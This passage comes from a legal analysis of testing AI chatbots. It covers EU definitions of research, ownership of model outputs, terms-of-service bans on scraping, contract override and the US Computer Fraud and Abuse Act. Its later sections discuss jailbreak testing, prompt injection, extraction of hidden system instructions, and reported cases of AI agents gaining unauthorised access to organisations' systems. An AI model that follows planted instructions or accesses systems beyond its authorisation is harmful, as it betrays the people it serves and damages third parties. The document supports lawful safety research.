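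The artist needs no exception to copy her own pictures if she still owns the rights, but she needs one to copy other artists' work, for example to check whether the generator reproduces her pictures more often than theirs. In Britain, a publisher could argue that her purpose is commercial because she hopes to be paid for any copying she finds. Japanese law probably permits the copying even if she compares the pictures by eye, since she is checking them for matches and not enjoying them.

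Good faith is harder for her to establish. If she sends the developer her findings with a demand for a licence fee, the developer may accuse her of using a flaw to extract money. A demand based on a genuine copyright claim is different from extortion, but HackerOne's text doesn't expressly distinguish the two. She would be safer reporting the flaw first and making her claim separately.

### The EU's attempt to define scientific research

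A tester who belongs to a research organisation must also be doing scientific research, which EU law has never defined. Stephen Wyber of the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21 collects clues to its meaning in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* The 2019 copyright directive confirms that research includes both the natural and the human sciences. The 2001 directive mentions "non-commercial" scientific research, which implies that research can also be commercial. But a recital of the 2022 Data Governance Act excludes research that a company does to develop or improve products. On that approach, a firm that looks for flaws so that its client can fix them might not be doing research.

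In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of research to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as part of a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR gives researchers more freedom to use personal data, which affects Ruth if the chatbot's answers contain details about real people. The proposed definition includes technological development and allows research to also serve a commercial interest. The research must still aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet ethical standards.

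Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, argues that the definition could influence other EU laws, including the copyright exception for research that the Commission is considering. He prefers a clear definition to leaving regulators and courts to decide case by case. But EU governments left the definition out of their first compromise text in the Council of the EU, a decision that the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

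A new version appeared in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators, it drew partly on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities had just adopted. In them, the European Data Protection Board (2026) recommends six factors for recognising genuine research:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- ethical standards
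- results that others can verify
- autonomy and independence
- the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that research for profit can meet this test. Ruth's study does well on most of the factors, particularly if she publishes her method.

By June, the Council's draft definition required research to be autonomous and independent, and its results to be verifiable and transparent. In the *Joint Business Statement* (2026), published by the Czech industry confederation SPCR, eleven business federations objected that this would in effect exclude companies. They wanted research to be defined by its method, not its setting. Their complaint seems overstated, because the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the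 Council* (2026) expressly allow companies to do research and use the results commercially. But an evaluator whose client can rewrite its report would have difficulty meeting the definition, and even METR might have to explain why OpenAI could approve what it published.

The European Parliament is more divided, and its two lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, have proposed opposing definitions. Salla follows the OECD's approach to research and development, while Kaljurand would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and remove the sentence about commercial interests. Another member, Axel Voss, wants to define research by "its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", whoever carries it out.

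Several of the amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research. Others, from the far left and far right, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. As Wyber describes them, these exclusions do not mention testing, so Ruth could argue that they do not apply to her. A company that tests a model to improve it would find that harder to argue.

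The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, but Parliament still had none four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). On November 27, before negotiations between the two had begun, Science Europe asked both institutions in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* to make sure the definition covers reproducibility research, which repeats earlier studies to check them. This could matter a lot for AI testing. If Ruth repeats someone else's test on a new version of a chatbot and gets the same result, she has learned something useful, but a court might not call that new scientific knowledge.

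Even a broad definition of research in the GDPR would not bring journalists or artists within Article 3 of the copyright directive, because that article separately requires a research organisation. To include them, the EU would have to change the list of beneficiaries, as ALLEA has proposed, or adopt a new exception without such a list. Broadening the directive's definition of "research organisation" would probably also widen access to platform data, since the Digital Services Act refers to the same definition.

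### Checking in advance or judging afterwards

An identity test, which depends on who the researcher is, has the advantage that both sides can usually apply it before the research starts. A newspaper can confirm in minutes that someone works at a university, and a university researcher knows which exception she can use before she copies anything. Under a conduct test, a researcher may have to wait for a court to decide whether her purpose was non-commercial or her methods were responsible.

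But an identity test leaves out many of the people who find flaws. The artist who exposed Midjourney's copying was not working for a research organisation, and GEMA, which found song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, is not one. Informatics Europe, an association for academic computer science, has asked the EU for safe harbours for academic security research. Those safe harbours would exclude both the artist and GEMA if the law defined "academic" by employer. A university post also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a professor can leak private data or use a reseller's fraudulent accounts.

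A conduct test seems better for copying. Ruth's locked folder of articles does the newspaper no more harm than an identical folder at a university, and if she misuses it, a court can order her to delete the copies and pay compensation. Britain's rule shows that a law can let anyone copy for research while excluding commercial work, although the two can be hard to tell apart.

Checking researchers in advance makes more sense when they want access to a company's internal records. If a researcher leaks thousands of private conversations, no later judgment can make them private again. The regulator should check her security and independence first, but it could do that for a journalist as well as a professor.

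For accounts, advance registration would be enough, and Ruth could register without working for a university.

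## Whether terms of service can forbid collecting model outputs

Ruth's script for task (b) saves the chatbot's answers to 50,000 prompts. If the terms she accepted prohibit automated collection, the developer can accuse her of breaking a contract even if she has not infringed any copyright.

It also matters whether the developer owns the copyright in its chatbot's answers, because copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that owned the copyright could sue a stranger who copied the answers from Ruth's website. Without it, the developer could normally sue only Ruth.

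### Who owns a chatbot's answers

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025 that a work needs a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still consider the human-author rule in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

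Thaler claimed no human contribution to the picture, whereas Ruth writes her own prompts. But the Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. When someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine chooses the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that if anyone owns part of an answer, it is likely to be a user who wrote a very creative prompt or heavily edited the result. The developer has a weaker claim than the user, and Ruth's request for chapter three of a novel gives her no claim either.

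The result is much the same under EU law. To be protected by copyright, a work has to be its author's own intellectual creation, which means someone made free and creative choices about it. A developer would struggle to show that its engineers made creative choices about an answer they never saw. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) cites the copyright scholar Sam Ricketson, who wrote in 1991 that national copyright laws had long assumed a human author.

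The UK, unusually, protects some works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of its copyright act treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. A developer could claim to have made those arrangements by building the chatbot, and Ruth could claim the same for writing the script. Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed* describes the provision as uncertain and little used. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes to remove this protection, but Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) notes that ministers have put off the final decision.

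Developers mostly don't claim ownership of their models' outputs. In terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI assigned any rights it had to the user, and Google said it would not claim ownership. Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 also assigned its rights, "if any", but only to users who complied with the terms. In the United States, Anthropic probably had no rights to assign, so a tester who broke the terms would lose nothing. In Britain, Anthropic might argue that it had kept copyright in the outputs she saved.

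Whatever the terms say, a novelist or her publisher still owns the copyright in any page of her novel that the chatbot recites.

The EU's database right is no more promising for developers. A chatbot fits the legal definition of a database poorly, and a 2004 ruling creates a further problem. The British Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, owners and races, and the bookmaker William Hill used its lists of runners on a betting website. The Court of Justice held that the right protects investment in finding, collecting, checking or presenting existing material, but not in creating it. The board lost because it had created the lists when it organised the races.

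A developer is in a similar position, because its servers create each answer when a user asks for it. The developer could point to the money it spent collecting training data, but Ruth is copying the chatbot's answers, not the training data.

### The clauses that affect testers

Developers therefore rely on contracts. Henderson and Lemley quote wording that dates from 2023 to early 2025. Companies often revise their terms, so a tester should check the current version before starting.

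OpenAI's terms of March 2023 prohibited any "automated or programmatic method to extract data or output", except as permitted through its API. Anthropic's terms of May 2024 prohibited scraping and harvesting data in ways the terms did not allow. Midjourney's terms of February 2025 banned automated tools even for generating images.

Because the contract makes an exception for the API, Ruth's script probably complies if it uses the API, but probably doesn't if it types the same prompts into the ordinary chat page. The API may not be a good substitute, though, because Ruth wants to know what ordinary users see, and a developer can give its public chatbot extra instructions and filters.

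A clause against building rival models, which developers use to prevent distillation, seems less of a threat to Ruth. OpenAI's version covered using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and she isn't building a chatbot. Microsoft's terms of July 2024 were broader, prohibiting the use of data from its AI services to improve "any other AI service", directly or indirectly. Read literally, that might cover a published test that helps another company fix its own product. Cohere's policy for its open-weight Aya Expanse model barred users from generating synthetic data for listed commercial purposes, including benchmarking, which could be a problem for the London auditing company.

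Terms can also prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, which mainly affects task (c). In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick its o1 model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

Ruth could also break a promise about the material she submits. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools and found that users frequently have to promise that they hold the rights needed to submit copyrighted material. The overwhelming majority of the terms also give the provider a licence to use whatever users submit, often for almost any purpose. If Ruth pastes in a newspaper article, a copyright exception may permit her copy, but she has no power to license the article to the developer. She could therefore break the contract without infringing copyright.

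The overwhelming majority of providers in the study could also change their terms at any time, while users could not. The terms may therefore change during a six-month project, so Ruth should save a dated copy each time she runs her script.

### Five providers' terms compared

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, examined what such terms mean for researchers. In November 2025 they collected the policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They copied out each clause of Anthropic's policy, which was the most comprehensive, and looked for equivalents in the other four. They then added the clauses that Anthropic's policy lacked and sorted them all into categories.

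Their summary table has 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. Only four categories appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activities, violence or hateful behaviour, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Platform abuse matters most for Ruth because it often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research on how easily users can breach guardrails, even if the researchers call it red teaming.

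Other researchers face different restrictions. OpenAI prohibited use for national security or intelligence purposes without its approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting approval. A security researcher with military funding might have to choose another model. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, which could affect studies of loneliness or political attitudes. Rules against impersonating humans could affect psychologists testing whether volunteers can tell a chatbot from a person.

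Google's terms were hard to find because separate policies covered its API, its Gemini models and generative AI in general. A researcher could read one policy carefully and still miss a rule in another.

The study is a useful survey of the terms, but the number of categories is a poor measure of how strict a company is. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, so those two companies were likely to score highly. A short, vague ban can also prohibit more research than a long list of specific ones. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only five providers at one point in time, and that interviews with affected researchers would help confirm the consequences they describe. They also did not measure how often companies enforce their terms.

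A proposed standard "Research Use" addendum would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive topics. This would suit a university, which already has an ethics committee. Ruth's nonprofit would have to find an outside committee to review her work, unless the addendum accepted another kind of oversight.

### When the law overrides a contract

Contract override means using a contract to forbid what a copyright exception allows. Some laws prevent this, but only for uses that their own exceptions cover. The table shows how the main rules apply to Ruth's articles and to the chatbot's answers.

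| Law | Can a contract remove the exception? | Copying articles for task (a) | Saving answers for task (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research exception (Article 3) | No, under Article 7(1) | The newspaper cannot enforce a ban on mining | Helps only where answers contain protected text |
| EU general exception (Article 4) | Yes | The newspaper can enforce a ban on mining | No help against the developer's terms |
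| UK non-commercial research (section 29A) | No, under section 29A(5) | The newspaper cannot enforce a ban on copying for analysis | May help while the UK protects computer-generated works |
| Singapore's exception for computational data analysis | No, under an express ban | A ban on analysis is void, but Ruth needs lawful access | Helps only where answers contain protected material |
| Japan's non-enjoyment exception (Article 30-4) | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
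| US fair use | No specific statute, and courts disagree | Depends on the court | Depends on the court |

The EU deliberately treats its two exceptions differently. Article 7(1) lists Article 3, but not Article 4, among the exceptions that contracts cannot override. A commercial tester may therefore have to respect a ban in a newspaper's terms that a university can ignore.

Britain's section 29A(5) makes a term unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent or restrict copying that the exception permits. The section doesn't affect a website's other rules. A newspaper can still forbid Ruth to share her password, for example, because that term doesn't restrict copying for analysis.

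Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is more generous because its exception also covers commercial analysis. Any term that directly or indirectly excludes or restricts that analysis is void. But the user still needs lawful access to the material. In the Act's own illustration, someone who breaches a database's terms to access it does not have lawful access, though any void terms are ignored. A ban on data analysis is clearly void and a ban on borrowed passwords is clearly valid, but a ban on automated downloading could be either. The Singapore Academy of Law's (2026) report on reforming the exception has separate chapters on access in breach of contract and on indirect restrictions.

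Japan has no express rule. A study group at the economy ministry suggested in 2022 that courts might well refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce terms that forbid AI training permitted by Article 30-4. That would help Ruth, but the group's view was only an opinion, and Japanese courts have not yet settled the point.

### Why unprotected answers can be easier to restrict

A case between Ryanair and PR Aviation illustrates an odd consequence of the EU's rules against contract override. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared air fares, using flight data it took automatically from Ryanair's website. Ryanair sued, as visitors to its website had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited commercial scraping.

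The Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights, such as taking insubstantial parts of its contents, and voids contract terms that remove those rights. PR Aviation relied on these provisions, but the Dutch appeal court had found that Ryanair had not shown the substantial investment needed for the database right. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the directive's limits on contracts apply only to databases that the directive protects, so Ryanair could set any terms for an unprotected database that national contract law allowed.

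So a company with no intellectual property right in its data may be able to restrict users more tightly than a company with one. The Court thought protection was still useful, because the owner of a protected database can stop anyone from taking a substantial part of it, while the owner of an unprotected one can restrict only users who agree to its terms.

The same problem could arise with Ruth's 50,000 answers. Suppose 2,000 of them contain long passages from copyrighted novels and nobody has copyright in the other 48,000. She needs a copyright exception to store the 2,000. If Article 3 applies, Article 7(1) makes a contrary term unenforceable, and its wording is not limited to contracts with the copyright owner. She needs no exception for the 48,000, so Article 7(1) does not apply to them. The developer could then enforce its ban for those 48,000 answers but not for the 2,000 that may infringe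 copyright.

In practice, Ruth can't sort the answers until she has collected them, so she could argue that a ban on collecting any answers also bans mining the protected ones. No EU court has accepted that argument for a chatbot. The developer might reply that answers from an infringing source do not give her lawful access to the novels.

The UK's proposed abolition of protection for computer-generated works would also have the unintended effect of removing one of Ruth's arguments. Under current law, she can argue that each answer is a work, that she has lawful access to it, and that no contract can stop her from copying it for non-commercial analysis. Parliament could avoid the problem by extending section 29A(5) to the analysis of unprotected text.

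Under *Ryanair*, national law can still strike out unfair or anticompetitive terms, and a developer still has to show that the user accepted its terms. The developer in Ruth's case can easily show this because she clicked a button to open her account.

### Three American approaches

The US has no general statute on whether contracts can override copyright exceptions. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, notes that the Copyright Act makes an owner's exclusive rights subject to exceptions, including fair use. The Act does not say whether a user can agree to give up those exceptions. Testers therefore have to rely on preemption, the rule that federal law (here, copyright) displaces conflicting state law (here, contract).

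Under section 301(a) of the Act, a claim based on state law fails if the right it asserts is equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether a claim includes an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. They disagree about whether a user's agreement to the terms counts as an extra element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on a CD-ROM with a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for profit. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it restricts only the two parties rather than everyone. Many courts have followed this approach. Under it, Ruth would probably lose on preemption, because she agreed to the terms.

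The appeals court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the rightholders to display them. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control the copying of text. Henderson and Lemley think this is very close to a dispute over model outputs, since the developer does not own the text either.

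A developer could still argue that, under the human-author rule, a machine's answer is not the kind of thing copyright law covers, so copyright law does not preempt a contract about it. Henderson and Lemley reply that preemption also covers unprotected material, such as facts in a book, and that facts have no human author either. Their reply is persuasive, but they knew of no case that directly decided the point for machine-written text.

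In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the San Francisco judge William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, asked a broader question. Bright Data had scraped public posts from the social network X and sold the data. Alsup considered whether enforcing X's terms would conflict with the purposes of copyright law, and found three problems:

- X would gain the power to exclude others from posts that belonged to its users.
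- X's terms would deprive people of fair use.
- X would control material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and counts of likes.

The judge wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". Rub's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024) praised him for finally asking the right question. But Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) cautions that the result might have been different if X had owned the posts. Like X, Ruth's developer does not own the content at issue, but the newspaper owns its articles. The ruling may therefore help her more with the chatbot's answers than with her evaluation corpus.

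In March 2026, however, another judge of the same court, Trina Thompson, rejected a preemption argument in Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which would have kept the case in federal court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains that Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She thought Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created obligations beyond copyright.

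A developer that sued Ruth would cite the Reddit decision. She could reply that her research is non-commercial, and that Anthropic argued for preemption when it was accused of scraping. That earlier argument would make a lawsuit by Anthropic awkward, though it would not bind a court.

Ruth may have little choice about where to argue this. Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of AI terms require disputes to be heard in the provider's home jurisdiction. For a company in San Francisco, that could mean the court whose judges disagreed over X and Reddit. They also found that 51% of the terms require arbitration, although many of those exclude intellectual property disputes. An arbitrator's decision would not set a precedent for later testers.

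### The argument that output restrictions are a mirage

Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictions on outputs are largely unenforceable in American courts. A developer has no copyright in the answers, so it cannot sue for infringement. If it sues for breach of contract, copyright law may preempt the claim, and a court may find a ban on competition contrary to public policy. Even a valid contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If Ruth publishes her 50,000 answers, a start-up that trains a model on them has not breached any contract with the developer.

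By early 2025, no AI developer had gone to court to enforce terms of service that forbid collecting model outputs, despite obvious opportunities. One reason may be that many developers train their own models on text scraped from other people's websites. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own ban on scraping could strengthen the lawsuits against it.

Their argument is stronger against some clauses than others. A ban on collecting answers is close to a ban on copying, so it is vulnerable to preemption. A ban on creating malicious code or impersonating real people concerns harm to others, so courts are more likely to treat it as different from copyright. Ruth's automated collection in task (b) therefore seems safer from a contract claim than her attempts to get dangerous instructions in task (c). Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators, rather than companies through their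 terms, to decide which uses of AI are harmful.

The argument that these terms are unenforceable is strongest in courts that followed *Genius* or might follow Judge Alsup. It is weaker where *ProCD* applies, and in the EU *Ryanair* weighs against it. The lack of lawsuits is only modest evidence for the argument, because a developer may see no need to sue a user whose account it can close in seconds.

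The main practical answer to Henderson and Lemley is that a company can ban users from a hosted model, which they accept. Preemption would give a researcher a defence if the company sued her, but it would not oblige the company to keep serving her. She would have to find a separate legal duty, and American courts seldom use competition law to make a company deal with someone. OpenAI, for example, did not need a judge's permission to suspend a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

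Closing Ruth's account does not let the developer take back the answers she has already saved on her own computer. If the developer closes it after 30,000 prompts, she still has 30,000 answers to analyse, though they may no longer be a representative sample. If she plans to run both tasks on one account, she should finish the ordinary prompts in task (b) before she starts on the jailbreaks.

She could also study answers that other people have collected, such as WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with ChatGPT. She can analyse it without an account, and her own contract with a developer would not normally cover it. But it includes only what other users asked, so she may learn little from it about the 1,000 texts in her corpus. If she used an open-weight model instead, she would have no account to lose, so its developer would have to go to court to enforce the licence.

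### What damages a developer could prove

If a developer sued Ruth and the court found that her script broke the contract, the developer would normally still have to prove that the breach caused a loss. In the first round of the X case, Alsup held that a breach of contract "without damage is not actionable" in California, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. An English court, however, can award a token sum for a breach that caused no loss.

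X then offered evidence about its servers. MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that X blamed scrapers for occasional server failures and slow service, and said it had avoided catastrophic failures only by buying millions of dollars' worth of extra capacity. In November 2024 Alsup found this enough to let part of X's case continue. *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025) explains that he allowed the contract claim over access to X's servers, but still held that copyright law preempted the claim over copying the data.

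Ruth could hardly do that kind of damage. If she spreads her 50,000 prompts over ten days, she sends about three and a half a minute. The load would be negligible for a service with millions of users, but a log of her request rate would help her if anyone accused her of overloading it.

The easiest loss to prove would probably be an unpaid fee. Suppose she uses a $20 monthly subscription to collect answers that would have cost $1,000 through the API. The developer could claim the $980 difference, arguing that she should have used the service meant for programs. If she uses the API and pays for it, there is no such loss.

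A developer whose reputation suffers because of Ruth's report might claim much more. But it would have to show that the breach caused the harm, and customers who leave because a chatbot recites novels are reacting to what the chatbot does. If authors use her results to win a lawsuit, the developer has to pay because it infringed their copyright, not because she used a script. A claim for sales lost to a rival model would also fail, since she hasn't trained one.

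The larger financial risk comes from indemnity clauses, which make a user cover the provider's losses if somebody else brings a claim. Newman and Sawicki found such clauses in virtually all the terms they studied. If a newspaper sued the developer over articles that Ruth had pasted into her prompts, the developer could try to pass the cost on to her. Midjourney once warned users in its terms that if their knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". It removed the sentence after researchers said the warning discouraged their work. Henderson and Lemley think copyright law might well preempt such a claim, because the platform would be suing over the infringement of a third party's rights.

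A developer that cares more about stopping the research than about money could ask for an injunction ordering Ruth to stop collecting answers or to delete those she has. An American court would usually require the developer to show harm that money could not repair, which would be difficult if it had barely been harmed. Other countries have their own tests, and an injunction may be easier to get there.

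Developers could avoid some of these problems by setting the damages in advance. X's 2024 terms, for example, charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. At that rate, Ruth's 50,000 answers would cost her $750. Courts can refuse to enforce damages set in advance if they are a penalty and not a reasonable estimate of the loss.

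## Whether testing against the terms breaks computer-access or anti-circumvention law

Ruth can lose her account and perhaps some money for breaking a contract, but accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime. In task (c), she signs in to her own account and tries to make the chatbot produce content that its developer prohibits. If breaking the developer's terms also made her access unauthorised, the developer could create new crimes by editing its usage policy.

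### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

*Legal Tactics in Cybersecurity Research*, which Sellars wrote for engineers, sets out several offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The one most likely to affect a tester is accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term includes practically any machine connected to the internet, so a chatbot's servers qualify.

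A stranger who breaks into a system acts without authorization. A person exceeds authorized access if she is allowed to use the computer but gets information from it that she "is not entitled so to obtain". A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

A company that sues under the Act normally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. If two engineers each spent 20 hours investigating Ruth's account at $150 an hour, the investigation would cost $6,000. But the Supreme Court has linked these losses to technological harm, such as damaged files, so the cost of reading her transcripts might not count.

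The US Supreme Court's main decision on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to see the record whatever his reason for looking. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either may or may not enter a particular file, folder or database.

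This helps Ruth, because the developer gave her an account and her motives don't change what she may access with it. However, the Court left open whether a contract can limit access or only a technical barrier can. A developer could argue that its ban on certain prompts is a limit on access. That argument seems weak, since almost any rule about how to use a computer could be reworded as a rule about access, and the Court had just refused to make breaking rules about use a crime.

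A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (later renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had considered a project much like red teaming. Researchers wanted to test whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender. They planned to give the sites false information, which the terms prohibited, so they sued first to find out whether this would be a crime. Judge John Bates concluded that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act's access provision, and dismissed the case because the researchers had no prosecution to fear. His reasoning fits Ruth's situation well, but other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision.

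In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Act's phrase "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages that need no login. The ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. A chatbot that requires an account is not a public page, though some developers let people use their chatbots without signing in.

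### Whether a forbidden answer is access at all

Legal scholars mostly discuss this problem as prompt injection, which means giving a model text that leads it to disregard its developer's instructions. The text may come from the user or from a document the model reads while working for someone else, and whoever wrote that document may be a stranger trying to steal from the person the model is working for. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney sensibly examine several types of prompt injection.

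Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that prompt injection exceeds authorized access because a successful attack gets past the model's content restrictions and reaches parts of the system that the developer didn't authorise the attacker to use. Kilovaty wants prosecutors to pursue only harmful and dangerous cases, and in a shorter version of the argument for the legal site Lawfare accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research. That would probably spare Ruth a prosecution, but she would still be guilty of an offence.

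The main difficulty with Kilovaty's argument is that a chatbot generates its answer after Ruth sends her prompt, rather than retrieving a stored one. If she gets it to write an insulting poem, it is hard to name the file, folder or database she has entered. The developer prefers that the model not write such things, but that preference concerns the program's output and doesn't limit what a user may access.

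Some results are closer to access. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, which are stored on their computers and kept from users. If Ruth got the chatbot to repeat them, she would be obtaining existing information. The same would be true, and much more serious, if an AI agent gave her another customer's email. Memorised novels fall somewhere between the poem and the email. A prosecutor could rely on the Munich court's view that memorised text is inside the model, but would still have to show that the developer had blocked access to that text and not merely instructed the model not to recite it.

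The Act's wording is much older than chatbots. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, the law professor Ryan Calo describes the Act's definition of hacking as remarkably durable, while acknowledging that critics resent its use against people doing accountability and security research. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, however, argues that Congress designed the Act for people who deliberately enter systems without permission, and that attacks in ordinary language strain it. The paper focuses mainly on text planted to hijack someone else's AI agent, and calls for expanding the law to deal with this. A broader Act could also apply to Ruth unless Congress distinguished a tester who prompts a model through her own account from a thief who misdirects a victim's agent.

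Agents create a further risk for testers because they can act on other people's computers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for what an autonomous agent does without human instruction. The Act requires intentional access, so Ruth would have a good defence if an agent unexpectedly entered a stranger's server, but a much weaker one if she watched it do so and let it continue.

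### Coming back after a ban

Suppose the developer closes Ruth's account on March 3 and she opens another the next day. Her position is worse, because the developer has told her to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures collected Facebook users' data with their consent. Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, but the company switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms alone did not violate the Act, but that continuing after the letter was access without authorization.

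That year the same court upheld a recruiter's conviction in *United States v. Nosal*. His former employer had withdrawn his access to its database, so his associates logged in with a current employee's password. Borrowing a colleague's account after a ban therefore looks riskier for Ruth than opening one of her own.

She can partly distinguish both cases. An automated notice that an account broke the rules is less definite than a lawyer's letter telling a named person never to return, particularly if the developer accepts her next application and payment. If anyone can use the chatbot without an account, she can also cite *hiQ*. But once she receives a clear written demand to stop using the service, she should get legal advice before she uses it again, even if she thinks the ban was unfair.

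### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users.

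The same policy partly answers the question that *Van Buren* left open. Prosecutors will bring a charge of exceeding authorized access only when the system's code or configuration closed off the area, not when the only barrier was a contract or terms of service. The policy also lists conduct that is not enough for a charge on its own, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which would have covered the researchers in *Sandvig*. However, prosecutors will treat a person as unauthorised once she has received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop.

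The part about terms of service helps Ruth whatever she is testing. The part about research is less reliable for her, because a chatbot that recites a novel doesn't obviously have a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs a security research advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council, points out that testers also look for discrimination, toxic language, inaccuracy, fake intimate images and copyright infringement. Those problems may matter a great deal to the public even if they don't help anyone break into a system. If a tester showed that a hiring chatbot marked down women's applications, the flaw would be serious, but the policy might not cover the research.

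Neither the department nor Congress has clearly closed this gap. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department said in 2024 that it was exploring CFAA protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne pressed the department for guidance on how its policy applied to AI, but introduced its own safe harbor without receiving any. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that the department's existing language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

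Even a broader policy would only guide federal prosecutors. It would give defendants no rights in court, and it wouldn't stop a state from prosecuting Ruth under its own computer-crime law or a developer from suing her.

### Section 1201 and locked books

Section 1201, the American ban on breaking technical locks, has temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which ones to grant after petitions, public comments and a recommendation from the Copyright Office. An exemption lasts until the next round, so its supporters have to request renewal each time.

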